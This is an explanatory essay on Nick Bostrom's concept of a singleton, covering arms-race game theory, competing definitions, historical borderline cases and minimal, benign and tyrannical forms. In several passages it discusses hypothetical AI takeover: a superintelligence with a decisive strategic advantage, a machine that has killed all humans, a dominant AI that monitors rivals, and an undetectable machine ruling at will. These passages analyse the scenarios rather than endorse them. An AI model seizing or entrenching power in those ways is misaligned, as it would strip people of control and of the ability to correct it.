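# Singletons: a single highest decision-maker for the world, in minimal, benign and tyrannical forms

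## Why powers without a common authority struggle to cooperate

In the study of humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. One example would be a democratic world republic, in which every country had joined one federation and only its elected parliament commanded heavy weapons. Member countries would still run their own schools and manage their own forests, but none could build an army strong enough to defy the federation, and the federation would settle disputes between them, such as a quarrel over a river. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), also counts a world dictatorship as a singleton, as well as a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A singleton may be good, bad or neutral.

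The world today is multipolar, meaning that it has several independent top-level powers and none can overrule the rest. The United States, China and Russia can sign treaties with one another, but no higher authority can make them keep one. Interest in singletons begins with a defect in this arrangement, which is that powers each acting sensibly in their own interest can together produce a result all of them would rather avoid. Dangerous arms races are the first example Bostrom lists of such global coordination problems, and he considers the ability to solve these problems the one essential property that all singletons share.

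### A two-state arms race

Two rival states, A and B, must each choose whether to race to build a new class of weapon or restrain themselves. Suppose we score each outcome by how good it is for a state, all things considered. If both restrain themselves, they keep the peace and spend their money on other things, so each gets 3. If only one races, it can bully the other, so it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains an edge and both have paid for the weapons, so each gets 2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

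| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so in game theory terms racing dominates restraint. B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained, a pattern known as the prisoner's dilemma.

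This can happen even if neither state is malicious or confused and both foresee it. Suppose the two leaders meet beforehand and promise restraint. Their promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so A still gains 1 by breaking its word, and A knows that B is in the same position. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described the same trap for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines at the scale of molecules. He reported an argument that rivals with this technology would face "arms race instability", in which each has a dominant incentive to escalate, and "crisis instability", in which each has a dominant incentive to strike first. He noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union occurred even though people had predicted it.

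Cooperation becomes harder as the number of parties grows. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a million people who all want the far future to contain beings that enjoy art, friendship and play for their own sake. Each person sees that their own contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so nobody contributes and such beings disappear. A single well-meaning state could not save them by subsidising their pleasant but unproductive way of life, because less scrupulous rivals would grow faster.

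How far this applies to real rivalries depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, because conquest is expensive, a state that trusted its rival would prefer to hold back, and good inspection might be enough to keep both from racing. If a double race meant near-certain destruction, worth 0 to each, a state facing a determined racer would do better to give way, so each side would try to hold out until the other did. The case for a common authority is most direct when racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

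### What an enforcer changes

An enforcer above both states would see who races and take 2 from the payoff of any state that does, by fining it, blockading it or seizing its weapons.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 0 by racing. Restraint is now better for each state whatever the other does, so both restrain and each gets 3. This happens without either state becoming kinder or more trusting. The enforcer never collects the penalty, because both states know it could and so neither races.

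If the enforcer catches every offender, any penalty above 1 is enough, because racing beats restraint by only 1 in either column of the original table. If it catches only some, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 works when the enforcer detects more than half of all violations, and a penalty of 10 works when it detects more than a tenth.

The enforcer must also be able to impose the penalty on a state that resists. If A could defeat it in war, or B could bribe its officials, the payoffs in the first table would apply again. This is why a singleton, by definition, has the power to fend off every threat to its supremacy. But an agency that can take 2 from a state that races can also take 2 from a state that has kept the rules, and nothing in the payoffs prevents this. If the enforcer's upkeep took more than 1 from each state, both would have been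 better off racing. Bostrom accepted that some singletons would add bureaucracy and inefficiency, and that whether the gains from coordination outweighed these drawbacks would depend on how the singleton was built and how severe the problems were.

Dante made this argument in a treatise on monarchy from the early fourteenth century. He held that when two equal rulers come into conflict, there must be a third, with wider jurisdiction, who rules over both by right. Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals need a sovereign above them, but in 1651 he declined to extend the argument to states. He wrote that because states protect the industry of their subjects, the lack of a common ruler over states does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without one. He thought leagues between states were lawful, and profitable for as long as they last. In terms of the table, Hobbes found the outcome of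 2 each quite tolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) contrasts his view with that of Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who argued in the 1990s that destructive technology has made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. Deudney rejects a world state as the remedy and favours arrangements of mutual restraint.

### Restraint without an enforcer, and where it fails

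Rivals sometimes hold back without a common authority, partly because they expect to meet again. Suppose A and B face the choice in the first table every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. Each restrains until the other races, then races for ever. A state that always restrains gets 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that races first gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is one half or more, so two states that are patient enough can keep each other from racing.

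The arrangement works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can retaliate the following year. Some technologies might make retaliation impossible. If one year of racing alone won the contest for good, the racer would collect 4 every year from then on. Racing would then be worth 4/(1 − *d*), which is more than the 3/(1 − *d*) from continued cooperation, however patient the state is. A state in this position has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or other means large enough to permit complete world domination.

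Much of the writing on singletons expects such a lead, if it ever comes, to come from superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) gave an early, stricter definition, which required a system to outperform the best living humans in every way, including social skills and wisdom.

A race can also end with no winner if it causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A terrible war from which civilisation eventually recovered would not qualify. If a disaster leaves no survivors, nobody can retaliate afterwards or learn from the mistake, so it can't be managed by later retaliation or by trial and error, which is how people have learned to manage most other dangers.

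Existential security is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It has to stay low because even a modest risk, if it persists century after century, will probably lead to catastrophe eventually. Those who favour a singleton hope it could achieve existential security by ending the races that keep the risk high.

Their critics worry about lock-in, where values, institutions or rulers persist for a very long time and cannot be corrected. Bostrom shared this worry. His 2004 paper argued that only a singleton could steer long-run evolution, but it also warned that creating one might raise the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, called for steps now to prevent an extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power, for example by spreading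 data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. Under that proposal there would still be several powers, so the difficulties in the first table would remain.

### From world government to the singleton

Philosophers and campaigners debated world government long before anyone spoke of singletons. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing in 1756, admired the logic of a European federation but thought that only a revolution could create one, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. In 1795 Immanuel Kant warned that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a single power ruling all nations would become a "soulless despotism" before lapsing into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. Scholars still dispute what he feared. Pauline Kleingeld holds that he opposed only the violent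 formation of a world state, while *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* replies that violent beginnings cannot by themselves explain the despotism, since Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence. World government became a practical question after Hiroshima. Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and from 1947 the United World Federalists, an American group, campaigned to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. These proposals closely matched the enforcer in the second table. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Soviet leaders saw such Western plans as an attempt to impose American capitalism on the world, and their opposition put a universal federation out of reach. Two rivals who would both gain from an enforcer may still refuse one if each expects the other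 to control it.

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He has dated the informal remarks behind his note to 2002, but he was using the term at least four years earlier. In a September post to an internet mailing list, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power without external competition, constrained only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. He also stated a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form in the fairly near future. In a November post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition, though he was sure that a singleton need not have a single mind and that the concept had "more to do with global efficiency". His test case was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competing colonists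 burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them. He thought that so much waste was incompatible with a singleton, so the coordination problem was part of the idea before he had settled on a definition.

Nick Bostrom used the term in a 2004 paper on human evolution. He wrote *What is a Singleton?* in 2005, and a philosophy journal published it in 2006. By then he had softened his forecast to the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, which he judged more likely true than not.

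The idea reached many more readers in 2014 through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where it is central to the discussion of what might follow if one project pulled far ahead in machine intelligence. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online reading group through the chapter on decisive strategic advantage. One participant took Bostrom's earlier papers to imply that an agency that could only hold evolutionary pressures in check would already be a singleton. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that he was not sure what a singleton with such limited powers would mean.

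## What counts as a singleton

In a 2006 note, Bostrom named two powers an agency needs to qualify as a singleton. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

An agency can have one of these powers without the other. An undefeatable alliance whose missile shield destroyed any army on the march would have only the first power if it could not collect a tax or settle a border. A medieval king had only the second if he taxed his whole realm and granted its land, but his barons could depose him whenever they joined forces.

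A singleton must have both powers, but it need not use them. A world government that could tax every household but chooses to tax none still controls taxation.

The definition also depends on who is within reach. Bostrom allowed that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart for causal contact, meaning that nothing one of them did could ever affect another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within its reach. Causal contact and practical reach can differ. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Its light arrives here, so a civilisation there would be in causal contact with Earth, yet nothing it launched today could arrive for 2.5 million years. Such a civilisation would prevent any Earth government from being a singleton if the test is causal contact, but if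 the test is practical reach, an Earth government could be one for a very long time.

### Later wordings

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defined a singleton by its ability to solve all major global coordination problems, and KatjaGrace summarised the idea in the same terms for her reading group. In the 2006 note, this ability was only a feature that all singletons shared. The 2014 definition covers more cases, because an arrangement might solve the problems without having the two powers.

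The EA Forum's wiki entry on singletons uses a third, even looser definition, under which humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent". It cites Bostrom's book and *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. A coherent agent pursues consistent aims and does not undo its own work. Humanity fails this test today, since some governments pay to cut carbon emissions while others pay to expand coal mining.

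The three wordings agree about a well-run world republic and disagree about some stranger cases.

| Case | Has the two powers (2006) | Can solve all major coordination problems (2014) | Humanity behaves like one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World republic with sole control of heavy weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal states that keep every important treaty but could not subdue a state that broke one | No | Yes, while the treaties hold | Yes, while the treaties hold |
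| World dictator whose policies change with his moods | Yes | Yes, if he chose to | No |
| Machine that has killed all humans and has no rival | Yes | Yes, since it has nobody left to coordinate with | No |

LessWrong's *Singleton*, another wiki entry, explicitly allows for a singleton like the machine in the last row, though it may seem odd to call that machine a world order. On that account, a singleton does not have to support a civilisation and might obliterate one on coming to power.

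The treaty order matters most in practice, because many people who dislike world government would be content with it. It is a multipolar order that works well under the 2006 wording, but a singleton under the 2014 wording, even though no one could overrule a large state that changed its mind. Most of the argument about singletons is about the choice between mutual restraint and a common authority, and the broader 2014 wording blurs that choice.

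Other passages by Bostrom suggest that he wanted both elements. His 2004 paper on human evolution describes a singleton as having no external competitors and a decision mechanism integrated enough to solve its internal coordination problems. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to a later chapter of the 2014 book, likewise describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. The treaty order would fail that test because any member could become an opponent. Another definition in *Superintelligence* requires "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. "Effective" excludes figureheads, such as a world parliament whose laws the generals ignore.

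### Bostrom's examples

The world republic and the world dictatorship are the most familiar of Bostrom's examples, but even in these cases "the agency" needs to be identified carefully. When a government in a world republic loses an election, voters replace the people who run the republic, but the republic keeps its power. The agency in this case is the constitutional order. The agency in a dictatorship is less clear. If a colonel shoots the dictator and takes over the same army, police and tax offices, the dictator was not a singleton, because he failed to prevent a threat to his own existence, but the regime may have been one throughout.

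A superintelligent machine counts as a singleton only if it is one agency. KatjaGrace pointed out that copies of a single AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still work for thousands of different owners, in which case nobody would have supreme power. Bostrom gives the related example of a "transcending upload" that achieves world domination. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain in fine detail and simulating its neurons. It is "transcending" if further enhancement makes it superintelligent.

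Some writers assume that a singleton must be an AI. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) describes it as a centralised AI that dominates all decision-making, and objects that rigid control from the top creates pressure to destabilise it, whereas nature favours decentralised networks. This may be a fair criticism of some singletons, but it is weaker against a federation, and Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals.

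Bostrom's two remaining examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. He counted the values and everyone who holds them together as an "agency" in a broad sense.

The arms race between states A and B shows how this could work. Suppose each state comes to care about the other's welfare as much as its own. Each then judges an outcome by the sum of the two payoffs, which is 6 if both restrain themselves (3 + 3), 5 if only one races (4 + 1) and 4 if both race (2 + 2). Each state now prefers restraint whether the other restrains itself (6 against 5) or races (5 against 4), so the dilemma disappears without an enforcer.

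But the states must want the same things for the world as a whole. Two states that each value their own supremacy above everything else share a value in one sense, but that value gives them a reason to fight. Even states that want the same things for the world may disagree about facts, such as whether a new kind of reactor is safe, and will need some way of deciding what to do.

The other example is a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom imagined a code whose followers must give one another preferential treatment. Suppose an agent loses 4 units a year by obeying it and gains 10 from the preferential treatment if everyone follows the code, or proportionally less if fewer do. When 30 per cent follow it, a newcomer would lose 4 and gain only 3, and so stays out. When half follow it, the gain rises to 5, so the newcomer joins, which makes joining more attractive to the next. Above 40 per cent,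 selfish agents have a reason to adopt the code, and it can become universal.

This requires that followers can tell who really obeys, and Bostrom made feasible monitoring a condition. He added that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A universal rule about table manners would not qualify, even if people enforced it faithfully.

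The 2004 paper also counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Ordinary alliances shift, so such an alliance would look like several agencies that agree for the moment. But Bostrom speculated that advanced beings might use mind-scanning and control over motivation to commit themselves verifiably and permanently to one side. If its members could never leave and it had won, the alliance could enforce basic laws on everyone as a single regime.

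### Borderline cases

The United Nations is not even a weak singleton, because it could not stop some of its members from doing something they were determined to do. Five countries have a veto over the decisions of its council. The UN has near-universal membership and the council has the authority to order the use of force, but the organization has no army of its own and relies on contributions from its members instead of taxes. Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that global institutions generally lack coercive authority and must depend on milder rewards and penalties. His example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking a bomb in breach of their treaty commitments.

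Solving one coordination problem does not make the present order a singleton. Assadi cites the worldwide campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where states cooperated without a higher authority. But the 2014 definition requires the ability to solve all the major coordination problems, and the same states have not managed to end their arms races.

A stronger confederation would be harder to classify. Assadi considers the United States under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. He finds it unclear whether it was one state or many under the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence in a territory. A worldwide confederation with the same arrangement would more clearly fall short of Bostrom's 2006 definition of a singleton. Congress could ask the states for money but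 could not tax, and taxation is one of the two features Bostrom named as under a singleton's control.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, it had the opportunity to use this monopoly to create a singleton. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group thought it might have succeeded by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, had a good air force by 1945, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

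Whoever is right, the United States was not a singleton in those years. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, blockaded West Berlin and then built an atomic bomb. Perhaps the United States could have prevented this by going to war, but that would show only that it could have acquired a singleton's powers, not that it already had them. In 1948 American bombers could destroy a Soviet city, but American officials could not collect taxes there or redraw the city's district boundaries.

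Ancient Rome had the second power, since it taxed and allocated land from Britain to Egypt. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, suggests that the heart of the empire was at times functionally isolated, when Rome was neither expanding nor under threat and its citizens believed that nothing beyond its borders was worth having or worrying about. Rome might therefore count as a singleton within its known world, except that this world included Parthia, which destroyed a Roman army in 53 BC, and later the Persian dynasty that replaced the Parthians and captured a Roman emperor in AD 260. Rome also failed to prevent internal threats, and in the third century it split for a time into three parts.

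An agency's supremacy depends on who can reach it, including those it has never heard of. Ruling everyone it knew of would therefore not have been enough to make Rome a singleton. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain when Cortés landed in Mexico. He conquered them with only a few hundred men of his own, though many of their local enemies joined him and European diseases did much of the damage.

By the same reasoning, an Earth government with independent colonies on Mars is not a singleton, even if it rules billions of people and the colonies have only a few thousand. If the colonists can build weapons that the government cannot stop, it cannot prevent threats to its supremacy. A colony that would collapse without spare parts from Earth does not count as independent. But as it learned to make its own parts, the Earth government could stop being a singleton without anything changing on Earth.

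Distance alone does not rule out a singleton. A government on Earth would need more than eight years to send an order to the nearest star and receive a reply, so it could hardly rule a colony there by command. Bostrom suggested giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and a duty to pass that desire on to any descendants. If this worked, the colonies would still belong to one singleton. This arrangement would resemble his example of shared values, except that someone would have chosen the values in advance.

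Under the 2006 definition, a singleton can coexist with any number of lesser agents, as long as they do not threaten its supremacy. One member of KatjaGrace's reading group argued that a dominant AI could never be the only one, since others might survive modestly in some niche or flee at nearly the speed of light. Another member, Sebastian Hagen, replied that it would not need to be, because it could watch the others and interfere only if they grew too powerful. An AI that fled out of reach and might return stronger would be a more serious problem.

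### Whether the concept is too broad

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code drew an objection in 2008, during an online debate about whether a single AI project might come to dominate the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that a good future needs a way to prevent atrocities everywhere, even in a private solar system where a sadist tortures captive minds. A commenter, Russell Wallace, replied that this did not require a singleton, because a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the sadist with star-powered lasers to make him stop.

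Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that Bostrom's examples of a singleton included a broadly shared moral code with provisions for its spread and defence, so Wallace's neighbours might be part of one. Wallace replied that if the word was that broad, we already live in a singleton, and he didn't think anyone would object to keeping that feature of the world.

His reply succeeds against a loose version of the concept. Almost every society condemns murder, and most punish it. If shared norms with some enforcement were enough, the present world would qualify, and it would be unclear what people who favour or fear a singleton were arguing about. But Bostrom's condition about coordinated behaviour excludes today's norms, because powerful states have started wars of conquest even though nearly all states have formally renounced them.

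The phrase "sufficiently prescriptive" leaves open how much coordination is sufficient. One way to tighten the condition is to ask whether the other parties living under the code could and would stop the strongest one if it decided to break an important rule. Today the answer is no for any large nuclear power. In Wallace's story, a hundred neighbours can stop one sadist, but if sixty of them had private torture chambers of their own, the remaining forty might not dare to try. A code that passed this test for every major rule would bind the strong as firmly as a world government could, and could reasonably be called a singleton.

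Under this test, a treaty order counts as a singleton if the other states would reliably combine to subdue any defector, even if it has no capital city or president. It does not count if the states keep their treaties only because each of them currently wants to.

### Whether any agency could prevent every threat

Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) suggests that the definition may be too strict. The author doubts that any agency could literally have the first of Bostrom's powers, because some threats may destroy every agency no matter what it does.

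The post calls a threat inevitable for an agency if it will eliminate the agency whatever the agency does, even if the agency can delay it. A universal inevitable threat is inevitable for all possible agencies. The most likely candidate is the end of the universe. In a heat death, the universe reaches a state of maximum disorder in which nothing can process information, and so nothing can make decisions. The universe might instead be torn apart or collapse, or an essential resource could run out sooner. Empty space could also be only temporarily stable, in which case a bubble of more stable vacuum could spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it meets. If any of these will happen, no agency can prevent all threats to its existence, and nothing meets the definition of a singleton.

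The objection is correct about the wording, but one of the post's own arguments suggests a way to fix it. The author argues that no agency could cause a universal inevitable threat, because the agency could have chosen not to, and so the threat would not have been inevitable for it. Every such threat must therefore be natural. If we require a singleton to prevent only the threats that other agents pose, it no longer has to prevent any universal inevitable threats.

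This restriction also suits the purpose of the concept, since a world government that perished in the heat death of the universe would have had no rival until then. Bostrom's 1998 definition already allowed for physical limits. A singleton must still prevent many threats, including rebellions, alien invasions and a subject's attempt to build a doomsday machine.

No government can reduce the chance of a successful coup to zero, so the definition shouldn't require a singleton to prevent all threats to its rule with certainty, even those from other agents. It should instead specify a probability and a period. If rivals have a one in a thousand chance of overthrowing an agency each year, the agency has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. It could reasonably be called a singleton in a discussion of the next century, but it would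 be rash to assume that it will shape the next ten thousand years.

With these changes, a singleton is an agency that can settle any major question in its domain and that no other agent or coalition within reach is likely to displace over the period in question. This definition is less elegant than "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", but it no longer requires a power that nothing could have. People will disagree about what is major and what is likely, though they can at least argue about particular cases.

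### Whether a singleton must be permanent

Many people now use "singleton" to mean something permanent. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of essays on how AI might enable world domination, describes Bostrom's singleton as "a permanent world government". In other popular summaries, it permanently prevents threats.

Bostrom's note does not define a singleton as permanent. He writes there that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it stop internal challengers from emerging. His 2004 paper also treated stability as a further achievement, which required a regime to regulate its internal affairs as well as to lack external competitors. In 1998 he predicted that a "permanent singleton" would form. If every singleton were permanent by definition, the word "permanent"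 in that prediction would be redundant, as would the "might" and the conditions in the note.

However, the confusion comes partly from the definition itself. Taken literally, the first power comes close to guaranteeing permanence, because an agency that could prevent any threat to its existence, at any time, would last until it chose to stop or nature destroyed it. Stating the period for which the agency has this power removes that guarantee.

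In May 2026 a commenter on an internet forum proposed a separate word, "Lonelyton", for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that effectively controls its domain. The commenter thought that "singleton" carried the hidden assumption of an eternal and perfectly stable agent. The commenter offered Rome, the Aztec Empire, Calvin's Geneva and the British Empire as past Lonelytons within smaller worlds, and argued that none of them escaped the pressure of competition.

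The new word leaves out both permanence and the ability to fend off threats. The British Empire at its height was the strongest power in a multipolar order, but France, Russia and later Germany could each refuse its demands. A world government that no rival could challenge for two hundred years would be in a very different position, even if it later collapsed, and "singleton" is a useful name for it.

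Leaving permanence out of the definition also avoids using wording to settle a factual dispute. If singletons were permanent by definition, predicting one would mean predicting that it would never fall, and a critic who expects every empire to fall would have to deny that a singleton is possible. It is better to ask first whether one will form and then how long it would last.

### World governments, hegemons and decisive advantages

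Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader than "world government", though people often use the two interchangeably, as the essay on the risks and benefits of one-world government does. A hidden machine that prevented wars could be a singleton, but it would not be a state in Weber's sense, because it would not claim legitimacy. A moral code could also be a singleton, without any government.

A world government could also fail to be a singleton, because it would lack supremacy if it could not hold its provinces together. A reader who replied to *Singleton* doubted that a single government would end violent conflict. The reader pointed out that existing states already suffer revolutions, wars of secession and terrorism, and that a government ruling a more diverse population than any of them might suffer the same.

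A hegemon is the leading power among several. It may write most of the rules and win most disputes, but others can still refuse it on matters they care about enough. A singleton has no equals or near-equals that it must bargain with. The two are easy to confuse when one country is far ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines a decisive strategic advantage as unrivalled dominance on the world stage, with competitors greatly outmatched militarily. A hegemon could meet that definition without being a singleton, because a greatly outmatched country with a few surviving nuclear submarines might still be able to deter an invasion.

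Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as one sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with such an advantage could use it to create a singleton but might choose not to. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes including willingness in the definition, so that an actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might then give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it. The essay gives the example of Eisenhower, who balked at the expected death toll of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though some senior officers had urged one.

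Including an actor's will in the definition helps to predict what the actor will do, but makes it harder to describe a country that could take over the world and chooses not to. Bostrom's definition allows for such a country. A singleton can also form without any actor first being able to take over the world. If all the existing powers transferred their heavy weapons to a federation at the same moment, they would create a singleton even though none of them had ever been able to defeat the rest.

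## How singletons differ in scope, limits and aims

All singletons have supreme power, but they can differ in how much they decide, what limits them and whose interests they serve. People often treat these as one question, for example by assuming that a world government would have to be intrusive, or that a well-meaning one would leave its subjects free.

A minimal singleton acts only to secure a few background conditions, such as preventing war, and leaves other decisions to others. A totalizing singleton decides, or shapes in detail, most of what happens in its domain, perhaps including where people work and whom they marry. Many singletons would fall in between, and the same singleton might be strict on one subject and lax on another. For example, a world government could ignore religion but require every biology laboratory to have a license.

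Some singletons would have no limits on what they decide, like a dictator who can break any promise. Others would be limited only by their own goals. A machine built to care about human health would have a reason not to poison a river, although nobody could stop it from doing so. A constitutionally limited singleton would have to obey rules that it could not set aside at will, because other people or offices could enforce them, for example by dismissing its officials or striking down its orders.

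A benign singleton's aims and conduct serve those who live under it. A tyrannical singleton uses its power against their basic interests, such as staying alive and not being enslaved. A singleton that kept the peace competently while its officials took a tenth of everyone's income for themselves would fit neither label well.

These labels are only descriptions. There is no settled taxonomy of singletons beyond Bostrom's division into good, bad and neutral ones. He also warned against expecting every singleton to have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand its own powers.

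In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) argued that, for ordinary governments, the question "Who governs me?" is logically distinct from "How far does government interfere with me?" A democracy may take away liberties that a liberal-minded despot would have allowed.

### Six invented cases

| Case | How much it decides | What binds it | Whose interests it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
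| **Disarmament federation.** It destroys heavy weapons and does nothing else. Member countries can dismiss its directors. | Minimal | Rules others can enforce | Benign |
| **Idle emperor.** He has an invincible army, stops wars and otherwise goes fishing. | Minimal | Nothing | Benign |
| **Peace machine.** It stops all organised violence, including revolts by serfs against the families who own them. | Minimal | Its own goals | Tyrannical |
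| **Guardian machine.** It chooses everyone's job, home and diet, and people live long, healthy and mostly contented lives. | Totalizing | Its own goals | Benign |
| **Jealous emperor.** He assigns work and marriages as the mood takes him and kills anyone who complains. | Totalizing | Nothing | Tyrannical |
| **Caste republic.** Its parliament regulates work, housing and marriage, and its courts hold officials strictly to the law, but the law makes a fifth of the population slaves. | Totalizing | Rules others can enforce | Tyrannical towards the slaves |

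Each answer to what binds a singleton appears once with a minimal scope and once with a totalizing one, and once with a benign singleton and once with a tyrannical one.

Although the peace machine enforces only one rule, it uses its power against the serfs' most basic interests. It owns no serfs and gives the landowners no orders, but it disarms the serfs whenever they rise. It would be merely negligent if it stood aside while they fought for their freedom. Before it came to power, fear of revolt gave the landowners some reason to treat the serfs less badly, and the machine has removed that fear.

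In a caste republic, limits on power protect only the people who can invoke them. The United States in 1860 had elections and independent courts, but these did not protect the nearly four million people held in slavery.

Some people will deny that the guardian machine is benign, because they think choosing one's own work is itself a basic interest. Berlin quoted Kant as calling paternalism "the greatest despotism imaginable", and explained that the paternalist treats people as material to mould for a purpose they did not choose. If Kant was right, scope and aims are not fully independent, since a singleton that made enough of people's decisions for them would be acting against their interests, however healthy they were.

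The answers may also tend to go together in practice. Berlin allowed that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other regimes. A guardian machine would need to watch people closely to plan their diets, so anyone who later gained control of it could use the same records to find dissidents.

### Power in reserve

"Minimal" can describe a singleton's conduct, which is what it does, or its mandate, which is what it has authority to do. It cannot describe the singleton's capacity, because a singleton has its powers whether or not it uses them. Even the disarmament federation could close newspapers and collect rents.

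The federation is minimal because its mandate is narrow, while the idle emperor is minimal only because he chooses to do little. A farmer might notice no difference between them for years, but it would matter if either wanted to do more. The federation's directors would have to persuade the member countries or openly break the rules, and the countries could dismiss them for breaking the rules. The emperor would only have to change his mind. Fifty years of restraint would be some evidence about his character, but none about his heir's.

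Joseph Priestley, an English chemist and political writer, made a similar point in 1769 about the American colonies, which Britain governed lightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes his argument that the power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay "the last penny they have".

The LessWrong wiki entry notes that a singleton would remove the choice between ruling systems. This is true even of a very permissive singleton: people under an idle world emperor could found a monastery or a commune, but they couldn't emigrate to a country where he is not supreme.

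### Freedom as non-domination

The idle emperor's subjects say what they like, worship as they like and keep what they earn. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would still call them unfree. He is the leading modern defender of republicanism, a theory of freedom with roots in ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as the power to interfere in another person's choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it and deceiving the person about it. Someone with this power dominates even if they never use it. For Pettit, a free person has adequate security against such power, equal to everyone else's, in the choices that matter most in their society, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs.

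The standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who never uses the whip and lets the slave spend each day as he likes. The slave may have as many options as a free man, but only while the master allows it. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit said that for the Romans, to be free was to be free of a "boss". His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out on politics but chooses to allow it at election time.

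The example is meant to show that counting acts of interference measures freedom wrongly. Suppose the slave gradually learns to read his master's moods and so avoids punishment more often. He suffers less interference each year, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming freer, because he is only getting better at coping with slavery. On the republican view, he would become freer if a change in the law reduced his master's power, but not if his master simply became nicer.

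Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for whether people have enough security. They should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. The emperor's subjects would fail this test because they have good reason to defer to him, even by laughing at his jokes and letting him win at cards.

People can also be dominated without knowing it. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that kept a few background conditions in place and was almost undetectable in daily life. Its subjects would feel no fear and flatter nobody. But if the machine could interfere with them at will, they would be unfree by Pettit's definition, and might realise this only if they discovered the machine.

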